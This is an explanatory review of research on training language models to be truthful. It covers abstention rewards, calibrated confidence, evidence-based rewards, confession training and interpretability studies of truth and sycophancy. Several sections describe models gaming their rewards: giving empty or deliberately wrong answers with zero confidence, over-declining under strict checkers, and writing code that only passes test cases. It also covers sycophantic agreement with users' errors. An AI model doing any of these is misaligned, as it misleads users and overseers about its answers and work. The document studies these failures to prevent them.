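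A model trained on checked answers can score higher because it gets more questions right, because it judges its own chances better, or because it declines questions it would have got wrong. Declining spares the user an error but doesn't answer the question, so a single "truthfulness" figure can obscure why the score rose. It also matters who wrote the checker's reference answers and whether the improvement extends to subjects outside the training data.

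### How right-or-wrong rewards remove "I don't know"

The simplest checkable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is always at least as good as saying "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this reward affects a model's behaviour on unanswerable questions.

One experiment started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, some of which OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote to make them unsolvable. For example, it changed a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015 to mention only "some positive integers", which leaves too little information for a definite answer. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

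Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 per cent of a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people. After ordinary PPO training on solvable problems, it declined 8 per cent. Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

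| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined (%) | Unanswerable factual questions declined (%) | School mathematics problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems restored the three larger models' habit of declining to answer, but somewhat reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, and the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a 2023 competition. It also fell more when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45 per cent, compared with 55 per cent after ordinary training. The smallest model barely changed when 10 per cent of the problems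 were unanswerable, and it needed a share of at least 30 per cent to learn to decline.

Training on mathematics alone made the models decline factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but I think that goes further than the results support.

The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all the aliens are, so a model that said "I don't know" every time would score 100 per cent. All the answerable test questions were mathematical. The results therefore show that a willingness to decline carries over to a new subject, but they don't show that the models could tell which factual questions to decline.

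The reward also depends on whether a question has an answer, not on whether the model knows it. If a model can't solve a solvable problem, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0, so guessing still gives a higher expected reward. This training therefore doesn't discourage a model from inventing someone's birthday, since that question has an answer.

The answers to the solvable problems came from the competitions, and o3-mini produced the unanswerable problems by rewriting existing ones. Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample of the rewrites and found that about 87 per cent met their criteria. Some of those that didn't may have taught the models to decline problems they could have solved.

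### Charging for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary questions but changed the reward. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. By the threshold calculation that Kalai and colleagues use, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is more than 50 per cent sure.

The training used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model produces six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If it produces four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is 0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. Training favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1, the model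 would learn nothing from the first group, because all eight rewards would be equal.

The training questions came from CRAG, a collection of factual questions with supporting documents. Another language model compared each answer with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues then tested the models on CRAG and on three other sets of factual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, averaged over all four sets.

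| Training | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 / 53 / 15 | 38 / 54 / 8 |
| Imitating the true answers | 25 / 75 / 0 | 41 / 59 / 0 |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 20 / 34 / 47 | 40 / 49 / 11 |
| Reward for right or wrong | 37 / 63 / 0 | 52 / 48 / 0 |
| Reward for right, declined or wrong | 31 / 21 / 49 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

Without documents, the new reward left the share of right answers almost unchanged and cut wrong ones by more than half. The model therefore improved by declining to answer more often rather than by knowing more. It was selective about which questions it declined, since about 60 per cent of the answers it gave were right, up from about 38 per cent before training. With documents, it also gave more right answers than before training, presumably because it had learned to use the documents better. The right-or-wrong reward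 produced still more right answers in both settings, but it made the model stop declining altogether.

The ability to decline carried over unevenly to the other question sets. The hardest set, MuSiQue, has questions that require combining several facts. Without documents, the trained model was much more cautious on these questions than the untrained model, getting 16 per cent wrong compared with 65 per cent. But it got 8 per cent right, so it would have scored higher by declining them all.

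Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' work on "I don't know", this experiment trained the same model both by imitation and by feedback. For the imitation version, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and substituted "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. Without documents, that model gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the model trained with the three-way reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training subject, the imitation model declined 91 per cent and solved 2 per cent, although the model had solved 83 per cent before this training. The model trained by feedback solved 85 per cent and declined 3 per cent.

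These results support Goldberg's and Schulman's view that feedback is better suited to teaching a model when to admit ignorance. One likely reason is that the model's abilities change during training, so a list made beforehand of questions it can't answer goes out of date, while feedback always applies to the current model's answers. Wei and colleagues found that adding such a list to the three-way reward made it slightly worse. DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs also did much worse than GRPO. When documents were available, 51 per cent of DPO's answers were wrong, compared with 19 per cent of GRPO's.

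### When the checker is too strict

The reward or the checker can make a model over-cautious. When Wei and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" with 0.5 instead of 0, the model's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 19.4 to 15.8 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 56.6 to 50.5 per cent. With a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", answering earns more on average only when the model has a greater than 75 per cent chance of being right, so it gave up many answers that were more likely right than wrong.

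Training failed more completely when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that compared answers with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then declined almost every question. It gave wrong answers to only 3.6 per cent of the questions, but it gave almost no right answers either. A rule that matches text can reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference answer. If that happens often, answering has a negative expected reward even for a model that can answer correctly, so the best policy is to say "I don't know".

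A checkable reward therefore still depends on someone's judgement about what counts as the same answer. A language model can judge this more flexibly than a rule, but it can also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues had three different models grade the final answers and got similar results from each, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from exploiting one model's grading biases. All three used the same reference answers, so this check wouldn't detect errors in those answers.

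### Larger models

The three-way reward also helped larger models, but less. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrong answers fell from 28.6 to 21.0 per cent on average over the four question sets. Right answers stayed at about 51 per cent, so again the model had mostly learned to decline to answer.

Wei and colleagues describe the result as comparable with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which is fair for errors, since GPT-5 got 28.3 per cent of the questions wrong and o3 got 32.7 per cent wrong. But GPT-5 answered about 65 per cent correctly, 14 points more than the trained Llama model. Their truthfulness score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 36.8 for GPT-5 and 29.9 for the Llama model. Someone who wants as many answers as possible would prefer GPT-5, though the Llama model might be better for a user who can easily look up a missing answer.

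Smaller models had more errors to remove. On CRAG, the truthfulness score rose by 32 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 11 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures suggest that results from an 8-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to what the same training would do for a leading commercial model. They don't mean that the method stops working for larger models, which may already decline many of the questions they can't answer.

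### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that can only answer or decline can't tell a user that it is 70 per cent sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and then a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. They used the combination of correctness and a proper scoring rule described earlier,

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is called the Brier score.

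Adding a score for confidence could encourage bad answers, because a model can easily be well calibrated about an answer that is certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward avoids the problem. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, where it is p(1 − p). The average reward is then p for correctness minus this penalty, or p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

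The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't have this property. If a model's answer has a 50 per cent chance of being correct and the model reports 50 per cent confidence, its average reward is 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 for confidence, or −0.19. It could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The deliberate error gets the higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

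Damani and colleagues showed this with a small artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34 per cent of the time. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to name an option that didn't exist, with zero confidence, and was never right. The logarithmic score did not cause this failure on ordinary factual questions, so the weakness may appear only when the model is often very unsure.

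Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require information from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. To calculate the calibration error shown in the table, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between the confidence in each band and the share of its answers that were right. An error of 0.37 means the confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

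| Training | HotpotQA: right (%) | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other question sets: right (%) | Six other question sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward greatly improved accuracy on the kind of question used in training, but hardly changed it on other kinds. Scoring the model's confidence as well nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but added almost nothing to accuracy there.

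A model can have a low calibration error without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 62 per cent of the time, it has zero error if it always states 62 per cent. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a randomly picked right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. This happened 50 per cent of the time after training on right-or-wrong rewards, which is no better than chance, and 69 per cent after training with the confidence score. On the other question sets it was 68 per cent, so this ability carried over well.

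The confidence figures carried over less well to unfamiliar question sets, where their error was 0.21, half what it was before training but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Results with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, were similar in direction, but no model tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the right-or-wrong model, which had never practised stating a confidence. To test part of this explanation, Damani and colleagues gave it the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, but the instructions alone reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model to estimate whether the first was right worked nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but less well on the other question sets.

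Two failures show how much the results depend on the details of the reward, training and prompt. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, starting from an accurate model, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but 0 per cent accurate. In another version, trained on mathematics after a short period of imitation, the model often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 per cent. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8 per cent.

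HotpotQA includes an answer key, and a program counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. The model therefore learned to estimate the chance that its answer would match the key. This is close to the chance of being right if the key is accurate and the wording is predictable.

### Forecasts of real events

When a model forecasts a real event, such as rain, its score depends on the outcome rather than on what raters believe. The model also can't have memorised the outcome from its training text, as long as all of that text was written before the event.

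A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast is. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 per cent. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.37. But the 30 per cent forecast scores better on the three days in ten that stay dry, so training needs many events for the luck to average out. Damani and colleagues' task with five options is a small version of this problem, since the model predicted a draw that hadn't happened yet. With the Brier score, the model's calibration error was only 0.02, which suggests that a model can learn accurate probabilities from noisy outcomes.

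*Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* (2025), by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to forecasting. Damani and colleagues adopted one of its changes to GRPO, no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a model makes two forecasts of 90 and 92 per cent for an event that happens, their scores differ by less than 0.004. If the forecasts are 10 and 90 per cent, the scores differ by 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both differences the same influence on training. Without the division, the larger difference has more than 200 times as much influence as the smaller one.

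Forecasting comes closest to scoring a model by real events alone, but people still choose the questions and decide what counts as an outcome. For example, "Will the talks succeed?" needs a definition of success. The score also applies only to the probability, so a model could give a good forecast with a false explanation. The training improves the model's predictions and its judgment of uncertainty, which may not help with an obscure fact it never learned, such as somebody's birthday.

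### Agreement with supplied evidence

In medicine and law, a right answer may be of little use if the reasons for it are wrong. Tamo and colleagues therefore rewarded models for right answers, for reasoning that agreed with the evidence they had been given, and for using the required format. Agreement with the evidence counted twice as much as each of the other two.

For each piece of evidence, a separate language model estimated how likely it was to support or contradict the reasoning. The evidence score is

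probability of support − probability of contradiction

and the reward uses whichever piece of evidence gives the score furthest from zero. If a scan supports the reasoning with a score of 0.85 and a blood test contradicts it with a score of −0.80, the reward uses 0.85. This keeps long records from diluting a clear piece of evidence, but it can also hide a serious conflict.

In the medical experiment, models read the records of heart patients in intensive care and suggested diagnoses. They were trained on 3,700 cases and tested on 1,000, with the hospital's diagnosis codes as the reference answers. The table shows results before and after training. The diagnostic score combines how many of the model's top three diagnoses were right with how many of the patient's diagnoses the model found.

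| Model | Diagnostic score | Right and supported by evidence (%) | Wrong and contradicted by evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 31.8 → 61.6 | 11.6 → 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 27.4 → 55.3 | 17.7 → 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 46.8 | 35.1 → 42.4 | 13.4 → 7.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 31.0 → 38.0 | 14.4 → 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 54.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 8.5 → 7.0 |

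The Llama models improved a great deal and the Gemma models only modestly. Tamo and colleagues call the last column "hallucination", but it leaves out wrong diagnoses that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts, so it isn't the overall error rate.

In the legal experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.7 per cent, well within the margin of error for a test of 173 questions. But the share of its right answers that had clear support in the evidence rose from 32.8 to 67.6 per cent. The model therefore improved mainly in how it justified its answers. Tamo and colleagues' main results don't include a model trained in one field and tested in the other, so they don't show whether the habit of following evidence carries over.

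Three of the models were also trained with rewards for correctness and format alone, and these versions had diagnostic scores three to five points higher than the versions also rewarded for evidence. The choice of reward therefore depends on whether a developer wants the most accurate diagnoses or the best-supported ones.

The model that judged the evidence during training also produced the figures in the table, so the trained models may have been over-optimised for that judge. Tamo and colleagues checked the medical results with a different judge. Every model still improved, but diagnoses that were both right and supported rose by only 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 points under the original judge. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the second judge was less sensitive because it had no medical training, but some of the difference could also come from reasoning that had adapted to what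 the first judge rewarded.

Reasoning can also agree with the evidence and still be wrong. If a model receives an outdated treatment guideline, the evidence reward favours reasoning that follows it, and the correctness reward can counteract this only where the reference answer is up to date. A supported explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, since it could choose a diagnosis first and then find a passage that fits. Tamo and colleagues recommend using the cited evidence to help people review an answer, not as a reason to skip the review.

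### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for a model's statements about its own conduct, whereas all of the rewards above apply to statements about the world. The reward is meant to get the model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut, even if its answer looks correct.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained GPT-5 on a range of tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. A quarter of the time, they instead trained it on a report it wrote after doing the task, which described whether it had complied with OpenAI's policy and confessed any violations.

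It is important to keep the task reward separate from the reward for an accurate report. Suppose a model earns a task reward of 1 for a program that only recognises the test cases. If admitting this reduced the task reward to 0, training would favour concealing it. If the model keeps the 1 and can earn more by reporting accurately, the rewards do not favour concealment.

This reward is closer to honesty in the narrow sense than any of the others, because the model is reporting on something it did. Such a report is also harder to check than a fact like the name of a capital city. A scorer can look for a trick in the program, but it may not be able to tell whether a false statement was a deliberate invention or an honest mistake, and a model can't confess to a mistake that it hasn't recognised. OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept. The method doesn't directly make the original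 answer more accurate, so a confession helps only if a person or another program reads it and acts on it.

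## Whether feedback changes what the model represents or only what it says

A false answer alone doesn't show whether the model is mistaken or dishonest. Researchers can learn more by running an open model themselves, because they can then record and alter every number it computes on the way to an answer. Several groups have used this method to compare base models with the chat models built from them. Most of these comparisons cover all of post-training (everything after pretraining), so they can't always separate the effects of feedback from those of supervised fine-tuning.

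### Probes, interventions and probabilities

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually several dozen. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the token's internal state, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the states at one layer. For the simplest probe, they subtract the average state for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction. The further a state lies along that direction, the more likely the probe is to classify the statement as true.

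Suppose a state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). To score a state, the probe multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The point halfway between the averages scores 2.5, which serves as the cutoff. A new state of (2.8, 1.4) scores 4.2, so the probe classes it as true. A state of (1.2, 1.8) scores 0.6, so the probe classes it as false.

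A successful probe shows that something in the model's states separates the two sets of statements, but it may not be truth. "Paris is in France" is true, widely believed and likely to appear in text, so a probe that picks it out could be detecting any of the three. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raises this doubt about its own probes, since pretraining largely consists of imitating human text. A better test uses statements on which truth and belief differ. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false claims that people of an earlier era believed with claims that were false even by that era's standards. The direction separating the two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the models seem to represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". Misconceptions that most people still hold would be a harder test, because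 the researchers might share them and label the examples wrongly.

Another possibility is that probes detect what the model itself judges to be true, whether or not it is correct. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) favours this explanation because the probes' signal predicted whether a model would retract an answer. The model's own judgement would be the right thing to measure when studying honesty in the narrow sense.

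Probes can also miss information that is there. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained on number comparisons where the rule was always "greater" got every case wrong at some layers when the rule was reversed, but a new probe trained under the reversed rule got every case right. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and found that common probes did not identify a direction that carried over reliably from one set of statements to another. Some probes did worse than asking the model directly.

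Interventions test whether a model's internal state affects its answer. Researchers can add a direction to the state while the model is running (steering) or copy a state from one run into another (activation patching). If the answer changes, the state can influence it, though the model may make little use of that direction in ordinary operation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, but steering a small Llama model along it made the model slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly made it slightly better.

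The third source of evidence is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. These probabilities are easy to measure, but feedback can change them without changing how the model represents the world. Hofweber and colleagues' credence and the bullshit index have the same weakness.

### Facts, truth and refusal before and after

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their chat versions and with versions that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. To find where the models stored facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's internal state from its run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The resulting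 maps for the Llama base and chat models were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

States copied from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but states copied from the chat model often failed in the base model. The chat model could evidently still use the base model's representations, and had developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

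The truth direction hardly changed between the base model and the chat model. Du and colleagues took a probe and a steering direction from the Llama chat model and another pair from its base model, and the table shows how well each worked on the chat model. A steering effect of 1 would mean that the model switched completely between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

| Statements about | Probe accuracy: chat / base (%) | Steering effect: chat / base |
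|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 / 95.9 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2 / 98.9 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7 / 92.2 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8 / 96.5 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 / 95.1 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5 / 80.9 | 0.62 / 0.66 |

The same method detected a change in how the models refuse harmful requests. Adding the chat model's "refusal direction" made the chat model refuse every harmless request, whereas adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. Since the method can evidently detect such changes, its result for truth is more convincing.

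Du and colleagues conclude that post-training generally preserves the internal representation of truthfulness. This seems right for plain facts, but the direction they found may partly represent the word the model is about to produce, because their prompts asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and they took the internal states from the last token before the answer. The statements they used also weren't ones that feedback would train a model to get wrong, since raters don't reward errors about simple facts such as which country Seattle is in.

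Confidence did differ between base and chat models, but Du and colleagues couldn't find the cause. They looked at "entropy neurons", which make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing their ranking, and found largely the same ones in both kinds of model.

### Calibration

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of various exams, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0. Scores on individual exams rose or fell, including a 10-point rise on one mathematics test and a 7-point fall on a writing test. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report as finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

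A model can become badly calibrated yet keep the information it needs to be well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* includes a quick experiment on a model trained by RLHF, which at first looked very miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by 2.5, which is called raising the temperature, largely fixed the problem on several tests. With two answers to choose from, this turns a probability of 99 per cent into 86, 95 into 76 and 60 into 54. Dividing by a single number can fix calibration only if the model is still more confident where it is more often right, so the training had mostly exaggerated its confidence. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

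Those tests concerned the probabilities of single answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied free-text answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 per cent. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly, including the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated.

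Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, like Kalai and colleagues' argument, starts from the fact that correcting miscalibration reduces the pretraining loss. To correct its confidence in a whole answer, the model has to adjust its first token according to how likely it is to end up answering "Paris", so it must in some sense have that estimate before it starts writing. This requires the model to predict its own likely answers, but not to identify the right one.

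The explanation also predicts where calibration can fail. When a model reasons at length about a mathematics problem, it usually can't predict its final answer at the start, and even base models were poorly calibrated in this setting. On school mathematics they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the next. Feedback training doesn't use the pretraining loss, so the explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after it, and many chat models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

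An earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found instead that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that three rounds of RLHF afterwards did little further damage. The two studies used different data, measures and kinds of feedback, and the earlier one found that unsuitable model-written examples did more harm, so neither stage is always to blame. The effect also depends on the reward, since Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence improved calibration. So did the method in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), which uses the model's own token probabilities to decide which of its answers to prefer.

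A model may be poorly calibrated on Nakkiran and colleagues' measure even if feedback has not changed what it represents. If feedback trains a model to give the same answer 50 times out of 50, the model counts as 100 per cent confident, even if a probe could still find uncertainty in its internal states.

### Tracing a sycophantic answer

Sycophancy allows a more direct test, because researchers can ask the same question with and without the user's mistake and see where the model's processing diverges. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), using seven small models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When they added a user's wrong belief, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, but it was lower when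 the prompt attributed the belief to someone else ("They believe").

Even the least sycophantic of the seven models agreed 46.6 per cent of the time, and one of the seven, Pythia, is a base model. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results for base models, although a weak base model may only be repeating the letter it has just seen.

Wang and colleagues followed the answer through the layers with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to turn the state at an intermediate layer into logits. They rescaled the logits of the four options so that the highest scored 1 and the lowest 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, but the user's answer did if they had given one.

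In these measurements, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer once the user had stated an opinion, although the paper's title suggests that the model first arrives at the truth and then overrides it. The fact was still in the model's parameters, since the same model could use it when nobody disagreed.

Wang and colleagues also copied states between the two kinds of run, and could reduce or induce sycophancy by doing so. In the Llama model they did this at layer 32, the last layer. That confirms that the final state determines the answer but shows little about where the sycophancy starts.

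*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to the title of Wang and colleagues' paper. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements presented alone were also among those that responded most strongly when a user asserted something false. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's rate of agreement with users' errors rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed (from 69 to 70 per cent).

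These results can be reconciled, because a model can represent "Sydney" as wrong without "Canberra" becoming its leading candidate, and the logit lens would show only whether "Canberra" leads. If, as Pandey found, the model judges facts equally well without the shared heads, they can't be the only place where it detects falsehood. They seem to matter more for whether that information reaches the reply. In the 70-billion-parameter models, switching them off had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other components taking over.

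He also compared two Meta models with the same pretraining but different later training. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with users' errors 39 per cent of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 3.5 per cent. The newer model largely retained the shared heads, and removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 points in that model and by 10.5 in the older one. In a controlled test, using DPO to train against sycophancy cut the rate from 28 to 2 per cent in a Mistral model and from 52 to 28 per cent in a Gemma model. A probe for one kind of falsehood still worked almost as it had before on the other. This is good evidence that training can make a model's answers more truthful by getting it to use information it already has.

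### Evidence that the representation changes too

Ying and colleagues found a change that Du and colleagues couldn't have found with plain statements. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive qualifications had given an answer. If a model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They then tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect these lies. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the probes ranked an honest answer above a dishonest one 74 per cent of the time before post-training and about 60 per cent after it, where chance is 50 per cent. The rate also fell for other Llama and Qwen models.

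A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together, including sycophantic answers, still worked well on the chat model. The model therefore still represented whether an answer was true, but post-training had moved its representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. This is plausible but unproven, since they didn't show that reversing the shift would reduce sycophancy.

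Pandey's probes carried over much better, probably because his sycophancy direction separates prompts in which the user is wrong from those in which the user is right, whatever the model replies. Ying and colleagues' probes have to detect that the model's own reply is false. A model could represent the user's error in the usual way but its own agreement differently. How models represent agreement also varies. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a Gemma model represented agreement about facts and opinions in much the same way, while a Llama model kept the two more separate.

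*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of what models represent and what they answer. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes of the models' internal representations ranked the AI text higher in about 83 per cent of pairs for chat messages, 97 per cent for newspaper articles and over 99 per cent for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance, and some were reliably the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, by an amount roughly equivalent to a fall from 50 to 41 per cent. Where developers had published a model from each stage, most of the decline came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on feedback.

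Simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the probes may have found features of style that the models did not associate with an AI author. Laubrock's second test, which is closer to truthfulness, had the models judge statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. The correction came mainly from how the models processed the tokens after the statement, though in one model the representation of the statement itself also contributed strongly.

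Post-training can therefore bring a model's answers closer to what it represents or move them further away. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model got better at telling AI writing from human writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but in chat messages it now tended to mistake one for the other, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats.

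### Long reinforcement learning

Most of the models in these comparisons had fairly light feedback training, while current reasoning models go through far more. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether Lambert's elicitation view holds for this heavier training or whether the training teaches new reasoning.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence for elicitation. Training with GRPO raised the share of competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved in one try from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. A small share of tokens therefore accounts for most of the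 improvement, but identifying them requires running the trained model, whose internal states may have changed a great deal to produce them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the internal features of a small mathematics model during training. About 86 per cent of the strengthening in these features occurred in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning to format its answers. Its reasoning improved more slowly. In one test, the model newly solved 29 problems, all of which the base model could solve within 64 tries. The paper still concludes that long enough training can add modest reasoning ability. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) reports that post-training also changes a model internally, helping it move towards better representations as it works through a problem.

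Two studies of factual recall are more directly relevant to truthfulness. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for answering simple factual questions correctly without reasoning first. Across three model families and three sets of questions, correct answers rose by an average of about 27 per cent from their starting level. The paper attributes the gain to easier access to facts the models had already stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that do reason first, although their reasoning became only slightly longer and they sometimes seemed just to guess better.

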